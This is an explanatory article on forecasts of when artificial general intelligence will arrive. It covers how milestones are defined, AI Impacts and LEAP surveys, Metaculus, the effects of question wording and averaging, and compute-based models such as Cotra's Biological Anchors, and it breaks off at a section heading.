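# Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and the standing of those published without peer review

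## What is a dated AGI forecast, and where are such forecasts published?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people can. A dated AGI forecast is a claim about when AGI, or some milestone on the way to it, will arrive. People in the field call such forecasts "timelines". They come from heads of AI companies, academics answering surveys, users of forecasting websites, and small teams who publish their reasoning at length.

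Two of the best-known examples come from those small teams, and neither went through a journal. *AI 2027* is a narrative of the few years after its publication in April 2025. It is by the AI Futures Project, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo founded. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimates when the computing power available for AI will match a benchmark based on the human brain.

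### Dates as probabilities

Careful forecasters rarely commit to a single year. They spread probability over many years, and a timeline in the strict sense is the whole spread. Suppose that at the start of 2027 someone gives these chances for the arrival of some milestone (the numbers are invented):

| Arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 6% | 10% |
| 2029 | 8% | 18% |
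| 2030 | 10% | 28% |
| 2031 | 7% | 35% |
| 2032 | 5% | 40% |
| 2033 | 4% | 44% |
| 2034 | 3% | 47% |
| 2035 | 3% | 50% |
| 2036–2050 | 25% | 75% |
| After 2050, or never | 25% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2030. The median, the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance, is the end of 2035. The 10% date is the end of 2028. A journalist could report the same forecast with any of these dates in the headline. The mode means little by itself, since this forecaster sees only a 10% chance that the milestone will arrive in 2030.

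Lopsided spreads like this one are normal, because a milestone cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive very late. The AI Futures Project, replying to a reader on its blog, added that growth in computing power and human research labour is projected to slow over time, which stretches the later part of the probability over more years.

Surveys have to estimate how each respondent spreads probability across future years from a few answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability. They fitted a gamma distribution (a curve that starts at zero and has a long right-hand tail) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. A gamma distribution treats the milestone as certain to arrive eventually, so the method cannot represent a respondent's suspicion that it never will.

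Confusing a forecast's mode with its median can mislead readers about how the forecast has changed. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected to newspaper stories saying that the team had postponed its predictions. The year 2027 had been a mode. When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was 2031. Several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, had compared the old mode with the date that the team's newer model produces when every input is set to its median value. That date can differ considerably from the median of the model's results when the inputs vary. The team conceded that it had not shown its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

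The same post distinguishes a model's output from its authors' "all things considered" beliefs. In January 2026, Lifland's own median for one milestone was about a year and a half later than his model's.

### Which milestone?

AGI has no agreed test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American policy research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. One requires AI that can do most economically valuable work at a human level. Another, "transformative AI", requires AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

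Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Although the two questions sound nearly identical, the 50% dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap that the survey team could not explain.

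The initials HLMI have no fixed meaning. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used them for "human-level" machine intelligence, where machines need only beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom required machines to do most professions as well as a typical human. Specialists also make mistakes about these definitions. Sarma and colleagues attach the Müller and Bostrom wording to the survey by Grace and colleagues in one passage, and elsewhere describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey question expressly rules out.

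The AI Futures Project uses milestones inside AI companies because it expects AI that does AI research to speed up everything that follows. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts an automated coder as achieved once a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place roughly where a company would rather rely wholly on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. After that comes top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. No company is likely to face the choices in the first two definitions in that form, so an outsider would have to infer that either milestone had passed.

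Forecasting platforms need criteria for AGI that a referee can check. Metaculus, where members of the public enter probabilities, defines AGI by four conditions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, finds these conditions too strict because they include robotics, and too loose because they omit long-running independent work and original scientific insight. Sarma and colleagues suspect that the need for checkable criteria narrows what counts as AGI and so makes the platforms' forecast dates earlier.

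Without such rules, usually called resolution criteria, a prediction may be impossible to score. The AI company Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but this claim was not defined precisely enough to be judged true or false. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines it more precisely and then gives it a chance of about 6%.

Two people can give different years for AGI without disagreeing, because they may be dating different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when ordinary products use it, and when it measurably affects society. In their example, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide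 productivity gains, though Sarma and colleagues caution that software spreads much faster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other events that people date under the same term, from a "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, to human extinction.

Some disputes remain even after definitions are clarified. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

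### Forecasts with an "if"

Many AGI forecasts apply only under a stated condition. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The team's August forecasts, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), were "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". In their survey, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" when answering the HLMI question, but not when answering the question about full automation of labour. These conditions exclude different events. A war that destroyed the main chip factories would breach the survey's condition, but on a plain reading it would not count as a deliberate slowdown.

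The size of the effect depends on how likely the forecaster thinks a slowdown is. In another invented case, a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, a 10% chance if companies or governments do, and a 30% chance that they do. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. If the 60% is quoted without its condition, readers will wrongly conclude that the forecaster thinks arrival by the end of 2027 is more likely than not.

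Conditions also make a forecast harder to score. If a forecast assumes no slowdown, but one happens and the milestone is not reached, the forecast has not been tested. This is fair as long as the forecaster said beforehand what would count as a slowdown.

### Forecast, scenario and recommendation

A forecast attaches probabilities to events, while a scenario describes a single path through the future in detail. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI agents that write code greatly speed up AI research during 2027, and AI far beyond human ability follows by early 2028. The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo and Lifland presented the scenario as a concrete story about which they were "highly uncertain".

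Lifland said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wrote down what it thought most likely on the main questions, such as timing and the government's involvement. It then had to fill in details it knew were individually unlikely, such as the exact goals the AI systems would acquire. Five independent details, each with an even chance, would all come true about 3% of the time, so a scenario can get most particulars wrong even if the forecast behind it is right. A scenario can also leave readers surer of the date than its authors are, because a story has to be set in a particular year.

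A recommendation requires premises beyond the forecast itself. In a November 2026 post, Lifland and colleagues give a date for the superhuman AI researcher, put the current AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They base the call partly on the date and partly on the claims that companies are not on track to make such a system safe and that China could probably steal the method for training it. Someone could accept the 2027 date and dispute either claim. Sarma and colleagues illustrate the general point with a government official and a venture capitalist, who might share a forecast but weigh security against innovation differently.

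### Where the forecasts appear

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to independent specialists before publishing it. The specialists look for faults in the method and reasoning, then advise the editors whether to accept the work, reject it or ask for changes. Reviewers of a forecast for 2035 can check how the authors reached it, but not whether it is correct.

To preregister a study, a researcher puts the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a dated public record before the results are known, so that nobody can quietly change the test afterwards.

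A journal article has passed peer review. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors have posted on a public server, often while a journal is considering it. Universities and institutes issue working papers, usually in a numbered series, as research still open to comment. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its expert panel on AI as a working paper in November 2025. For an institute report, the authors' own organisation decides what checking is needed. RAND put the review by Sarma and colleagues through internal quality assurance and a review process, and the authors disclose that large language models wrote most of the prose under human direction. Authors publish a blog post when they think it is ready. They may well have consulted experts first (the Redwood Research post includes thanks to eight people for comments), but they chose those readers and could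 ignore their comments.

A work can move between these categories. The survey by Grace and colleagues appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

Sarma and colleagues found that most AGI forecasting is published outside indexed academic journals, on research organisations' blogs, discussion forums and prediction platforms, and in independent analyses. They nonetheless call these sources highly influential, and say that *Biological Anchors* and a later model by Tom Davidson shape expectations in research, industry and government. They say their review is not systematic, so this description reflects the team's knowledge of the field and not a count, but their reference lists support it.

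Speed is the most obvious reason to publish these forecasts outside journals. The survey by Grace and colleagues took two years to get from its questionnaires to a journal. While the RAND team was writing, four leading AI companies released major new models within 25 days. The November 2026 post by Lifland and colleagues replaced August forecasts that were less than three months old. On a journal's schedule, the August forecasts would have appeared long after their authors had abandoned them. Lifland and colleagues said they wanted to publish quickly, acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, and asked for corrections.

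Length and format probably matter as well, because journals have page limits and little room for interactive features. *AI 2027* has a dashboard of figures that changes as the reader scrolls, and the team's later model runs on a website where visitors can explore the forecasts.

Cotra developed *Biological Anchors* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which also published Davidson's model. A funder that wants a forecast to guide its own decisions has little reason to wait for peer review.

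Few journals seem suited to dated AGI forecasts. Those that have published on the subject accepted the survey by Grace and colleagues and, in 2014, a study of famous past predictions about AI. Reviewers could examine the evidence in both. A book-length argument for a particular date draws on computer science, economics and much personal judgement, and it is not obvious which specialists an editor would ask to review it.

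## What do surveys and forecasting panels say, and how far does the answer depend on the question?

Organisers of surveys and forecasting panels ask people when they expect a milestone to arrive, then combine the answers into one probability distribution, without using a model of AI progress. The resulting date depends on how they word the question, how they combine the answers and who replies. In the longest-running series of surveys of AI researchers, changing the wording moves the date by decades.

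### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the October 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found working email addresses for about 18,500 of them. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, sent at least four reminders, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. To keep the survey short, they put most questions to a random subset of respondents. They analysed 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labour.

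The headline date is the year when the average of the respondents' fitted probability curves reaches 50%. For HLMI, the average reaches 10% by 2027 and 50% in 2047.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the smaller 2016 round, which drew on 352 researchers from two conferences.

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures below for that round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 responses, after removing people it had invited by mistake.

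| Round | Responses (rate) | HLMI, 50% date | Full automation of labour, 50% date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round, where the journal paper has 2060.)

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues, up from two in 2022, but this does not explain the shift, because researchers from the original two venues gave almost the same date in 2023 as the rest.

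It is less clear what the respondents had changed their minds about. Grace and colleagues also asked about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Across the 32 tasks in both rounds, the 50% date moved earlier by an average of only one year. For 15 of the 18 tasks also asked about in 2016, the date had moved later by 2023, although the date for HLMI had moved earlier. Researchers who worked out an HLMI date from the tasks it involves would probably not produce this pattern. The respondents may have been reporting a general impression of how fast the field was moving, in a year that began shortly after ChatGPT's release.

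### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues asked every timing question in two ways. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years would pass before the milestone became that likely. The other half received fixed periods and estimated the probability of reaching the milestone within each. Respondents were randomly assigned to a version, so the two groups should have held similar views.

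Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers. The median answers on HLMI were:

| Asked for a number of years | Median answer | Asked for a probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until a 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| Until a 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| Until a 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

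The median respondent gave a 50% chance within 20 years under one version of the question and within 40 under the other. The fitted and averaged curves give 17 and 34 years. A survey that used only one version would have reported about 2040 or about 2057, depending on the version, and the published date of 2047 combines the two.

One possible reason is that respondents take the numbers in a question as a cue to what a normal answer is. Someone asked about periods of 10, 20 and 40 years may think 40 years is an ordinary wait, while someone given an empty box has no such cue. The 2016 and 2022 rounds had the same bias, with later dates from people who gave probabilities.

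The change between survey rounds is more reliable than the date from any single round. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Because the team repeats both versions of the question in each round, the effect of the question's wording should largely cancel when a reader compares rounds, but it does not cancel when someone compares a single round's date with a forecast from elsewhere.

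### Tasks or occupations

The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is harder to justify. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but respondents in every round have put it more than half a century later.

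Besides the instruction to assume no major disruption, which came only with the HLMI question, Grace and colleagues point to the questions asked before the one about full automation. Respondents first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They were then asked to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to give a date for that too. Someone who has just thought about the job hardest to automate may well give a later date than someone who has read a single sentence about "every task". This explanation is plausible, but the team does not commit to it.

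Another weakness of the 2116 date is that it relies on extrapolation. The longest period the team offered in the full-automation question was 50 years, and respondents gave an average probability of about 25% that full automation would arrive within it. For many respondents, the 50% date lies beyond any period the team asked about and comes from the fitted curve.

Adamczewski proposes treating the two questions as different wordings of one question and pooling the answers. Together with his other changes to the method, this gives a 50% chance that the milestone is reached by 2073. He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, and it makes sense only if respondents understood the two milestones as the same event. But he has a good reason for wanting a single figure. He found that other writers had reported the HLMI date far more widely than the full-automation date, so most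 readers have seen the earlier of two conflicting dates.

A change in definition can also make surprisingly little difference. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey that used the easier "human-level" definition. Researchers contacted for the first time gave a 50% chance of reaching that level by 2060, while the 2016 survey's 50% date for the much stricter HLMI was 2061. The samples differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that respondents may be forecasting a general idea of human-level AI and paying little attention to the exact definition.

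### Averaging people who disagree

Respondents also disagree more than a single date can show. Among those the team asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, the 15th percentile was 7 years and the 85th was 50 years, according to Adamczewski's figures. Few respondents seem to have realised how much they differed. When Grace and colleagues asked a subset how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

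Because opinions vary so much, the method of averaging matters. If three people put the chance of a milestone by 2045 at 90%, 20% and 10% (invented numbers), the mean is 40% and the median is 20%. Grace and colleagues use the mean, which gives weight to a confident minority. Adamczewski uses the median and finds that it produces later dates than the mean at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones. He rates his confidence that the median is better as "very low".

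Neither average describes the answers on full automation well. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. Under the original method, the mean probability of full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority think it is extremely distant or impossible.

He suggests reporting two points and the spread of opinion. In his pooled analysis, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%. This is clumsier than "2047", but it gives readers a much better idea of how the researchers answered.

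### The LEAP panel

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) returns to the same people, so changes in its results are less likely to come from changes in who answered. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also questions members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

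The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
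- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same post paraphrases this as beating "top human performance", which would be a higher bar.

The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert answered 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

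The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Putting it back means multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall 50% date lies between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between those years. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two questions, and it may not match any individual panellist's view. But the headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would still overstate what the panel said.

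It is also odd that LEAP's conditional date is eight years later than AI Impacts' HLMI date from December 2024, because LEAP's milestone is easier in two respects. HLMI covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows five times the cost. Two other requirements make LEAP's milestone harder, since the system must be on sale and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies. Those requirements might account for a few years of the gap. Differences between the two groups, or in how the organisers put the question, may account for the rest.

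In summer 2025 and again in this wave, the institute asked panellists to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer.

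### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The same institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 forecasters, some of them superforecasters and others subject specialists, to forecast catastrophes and argue over their reasons. It closed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

Its best-known result, which Grace and colleagues summarise, concerns the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The 88 superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%, while the AI experts gave 3%, about eight times as much. But in LEAP, the experts and superforecasters are only three years apart on when AGI will arrive, and the superforecasters give the earlier date.

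The same research produced an extreme example of the effect of wording. When the organisers asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI, the answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million if the question included examples of the odds of rare events. Grace and colleagues expect AI researchers to be less suggestible because of their training in quantitative work, but they do not rule out a similar effect.

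### Metaculus

Members of Metaculus can enter a forecast and revise it at any time, and the site displays a running median. Its two main AGI questions each require a single system to pass four tests. For the easier question, on "weakly general" AI, the system must pass as human in conversation, solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, score well on the mathematics section of an American college-entrance exam, and master an old Atari game. For the harder one, it must pass a longer and more adversarial conversation test, assemble a model car from instructions, score highly on exam questions from many fields, and solve programming problems like those used in job interviews.

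Grace and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Sarma and colleagues say that the forecast under the site's criteria went from 50 years away to five, even where those criteria include robotics.

The 2031 date is 11 years earlier than the HLMI date that researchers gave in December 2024. Part of the difference must come from the milestones, because a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most jobs. Part may come from the forecasters, who choose which questions to answer and may already be impressed by AI. We can't tell from the two medians alone how much each contributes.

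An even looser definition brings the date closer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Under that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Yet 52.4% thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll shows that some researchers think AGI already exists, though others place it decades away. With about a hundred respondents, the poll is weak evidence about the whole field.

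### Who replies

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 85% of the people contacted did not respond. If they would have answered differently, the published date is wrong for the field as a whole. If, for example, respondents gave an average chance of 50% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, and everyone else would have given 40%, the true average would be 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 40, or 41.5%, and the date when it reached 50% would be later than 2047.

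In *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys she has led since 2016, Katja Grace argues that a large bias of this kind is unlikely. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. She accepts that AI safety researchers are probably keener to take part, but thinks there are too few of them to affect the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little about these impacts gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as the whole group.

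That last check concerns extinction, and its result may not hold for answers about dates. The best evidence on dates is Grace and colleagues' comparison of 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. The share working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply, though citation counts had no significant effect on the dates respondents gave for HLMI.

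Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply, so the published date may be slightly too late. In 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Asian respondents also expected HLMI sooner, in 30 years compared with 74 for North Americans.

AI Impacts may also miss relevant people when it chooses whom to invite. It finds respondents through their publications, and Portfolio reports the survey team's view that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. These researchers see new systems first, but they also have money and reputation invested in rapid progress, so including more of them would add both information and a possible bias.

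### Knowledge of AI against skill at forecasting

Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers are worth asking because they know the technology and have watched it develop. But they also cite research in which subject experts forecast poorly, and they describe their respondents as experts in AI and not in forecasting.

In 2023 the team had to discard answers from 206 people who had given probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because a milestone reached by one date has also been reached by any later date. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Selection bias is less of a concern with so few enthusiasts, but most of the answers were quick judgements on a subject the respondents had not studied closely.

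Averaging tends to cancel errors when some researchers guess too early and others too late. It doesn't remove errors that most respondents share, such as those caused by whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. A larger sample would therefore make the blend of 17 and 34 years more precise without showing which figure is more trustworthy.

Superforecasters have shown skill on questions that resolved soon enough to be scored, but it is uncertain how much of that skill carries over to events decades away. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, experts and superforecasters differ less than one might expect. Asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success, the experts gave a median of 2030, the superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. The experts' and superforecasters' conditional dates for AGI differ by three years.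 In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, by contrast, replacing "task" with "occupation" and changing the questions around it moved the date by 69 years.

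## How do models based on computing power arrive at a date?

A forecaster using a compute-based model makes two estimates. The first is how much computation it would take to train the AI in question, which falls as algorithms improve. The second is how much computation a developer can afford for one training run, which grows as chips get cheaper and budgets rise. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

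### A toy calculation

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that training AGI with today's algorithms would take 10³³ arithmetic operations, and that better algorithms halve that number every 2.5 years. Suppose also that the largest training run so far used 10²⁷ operations, and that the size of the largest run grows fivefold each year.

The gap is a factor of a million, or six orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Bigger training runs close about 0.70 orders of magnitude a year and better algorithms close about 0.12. Dividing 6 by 0.82 gives about 7.3 years. Changing one number at a time gives:

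| Change to the example | Years until AGI is affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3 |
| The need is 1,000 times larger | 11.0 |
| The largest run only doubles each year | 14.2 |
| Growth slows from fivefold to twofold after five years | 9.5 |
| Better algorithms cut the need threefold each year | 5.1 |

Nobody knows how much computation AGI needs, but underestimating it by a factor of 1,000 adds less than four years here, while a mistake about the growth rate can double the wait. The amount needed matters more when growth is slow. If the largest run only doubles each year, the same factor of 1,000 adds about seven years.

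Forecasters often combine the two trends into "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for improvements in algorithms. In the unchanged example, effective compute grows about 6.6-fold a year.

### The anchors and their weights

The best-known model of this kind is *Biological Anchors* (Cotra 2020, in full *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*). It is now a historical document, because in 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast a decade earlier, and later measurements have superseded one of her main inputs. Later models still use its structure.

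AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Cotra, defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that makes economic growth about ten times faster. At 20–30% growth a year, the world economy would double in less than four years.

Cotra used biology to estimate the computation needed. She estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020. Existing neural networks have a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. From that ratio she estimated that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

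The computation needed for training is then a product:

operations per second of the model's experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

The middle term is the "effective horizon", roughly how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. The number of data points grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, which Cotra based on experiments with language models. A reader commenting on her later update gives her median as 22 trillion data points. With that many data points and 10¹⁶ operations a second, the total is about 2 × 10²⁹ operations for a horizon of one second, 2 × 10³⁴ for one day, and 7 × 10³⁶ for one year.

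Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. A model that handles customer-service calls gets feedback within minutes. Learning a new skill from scratch might take months of experience per attempt, and she thought a transformative model might need that ability. She therefore treated short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses, and added three that rest on other biological quantities:

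| Hypothesis | Basis for the computation needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes over a human lifetime, times about 1,000 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within hours or days | 30% |
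| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | 10% |

She also adjusted for what companies had already tried. Training AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft, took about 10²³ operations and cost about $1 million. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have trained one. She therefore gave amounts below 10²³ almost no probability and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis.

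She also uses AlphaStar to argue for the 90% chance that evolution's computation or less would suffice. She estimates that AlphaStar's whole training run used as much computation as our evolutionary ancestors did in less than one second. If evolution were the right measure, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

The individual weights have much weaker support. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of computing power or less would be enough, but could see how someone else might choose one third.

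### From a quantity of computation to a year

To date the crossing, Cotra forecast algorithms, hardware prices and spending.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that a 2019 image classifier needed 44 times less computation to match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 system, which means the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards transformative AI because researchers cannot directly optimise the training of a system that nobody has built, so she assumed a halving time of two to three years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes her acknowledging that she had spent less time on this input than on the other main ones.

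She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years or so until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She based that ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

The chance of transformative AI by a given year is then roughly the share of the weighted distribution below the amount of computing power affordable in that year. Cotra (2022) summarised the result in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* as a chance of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

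Cotra's own alternative inputs produced very different dates. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a check on forecasts used by one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, lists a 2% chance by 2036 in her conservative case, 18% in her best guess and 45% in her aggressive case. The median date in the conservative case was 2090. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra told readers that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked them not to share the key charts separately from the report.

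### Objections, and the reply that the model only sets bounds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in December 2021. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, paraphrased him in *Bio Anchors* as saying that people keep making estimates from biology, and that shortly before AGI arrives they will still be publishing estimates that it is 30 years away.

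Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 by spending more on the methods of the time, but by 1920 engineers could build one. A halving time for the computation needed cannot account for an invention like that, because the old method fails at any scale.

He had a separate reason for thinking 2050 was too late. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find something better. AGI would then come before 2050 if existing methods worked sooner than Cotra expected or if researchers found better ones in time.

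The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restates the assumption that computation will keep getting cheaper. If prices fall for long enough, someone can eventually afford even the computation needed to simulate evolution. He also noticed that Cotra's forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers. The economist David Roodman, in a 2020 review summarised under *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, objected mainly to the draft's "ecumenical" approach.

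Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended the report in two posts. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he argued that most of Yudkowsky's criticism is aimed at assumptions that Cotra explicitly does not make about how developers will build transformative AI and how closely anyone's overall timelines should follow the compute estimates. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised but still found the method useful, because he wanted limits on the plausible dates and did not need an exact one. His own forecast was similarly loose: more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds this century.

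This reply answers the complaint that nobody can know the year. It is a weaker defense of a model whose early bound is wrong, and anyone preparing for AGI needs that bound most. It also doesn't determine how readers use the median. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky alleged that badly founded timelines had steered AI safety funding, and he gave Cotra's 30-year median as his example. Cotra's model also gave about a 15% chance within 16 years, so a funder who planned only for 2050 would have misread it.

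### A forecast that leaves computation needs out

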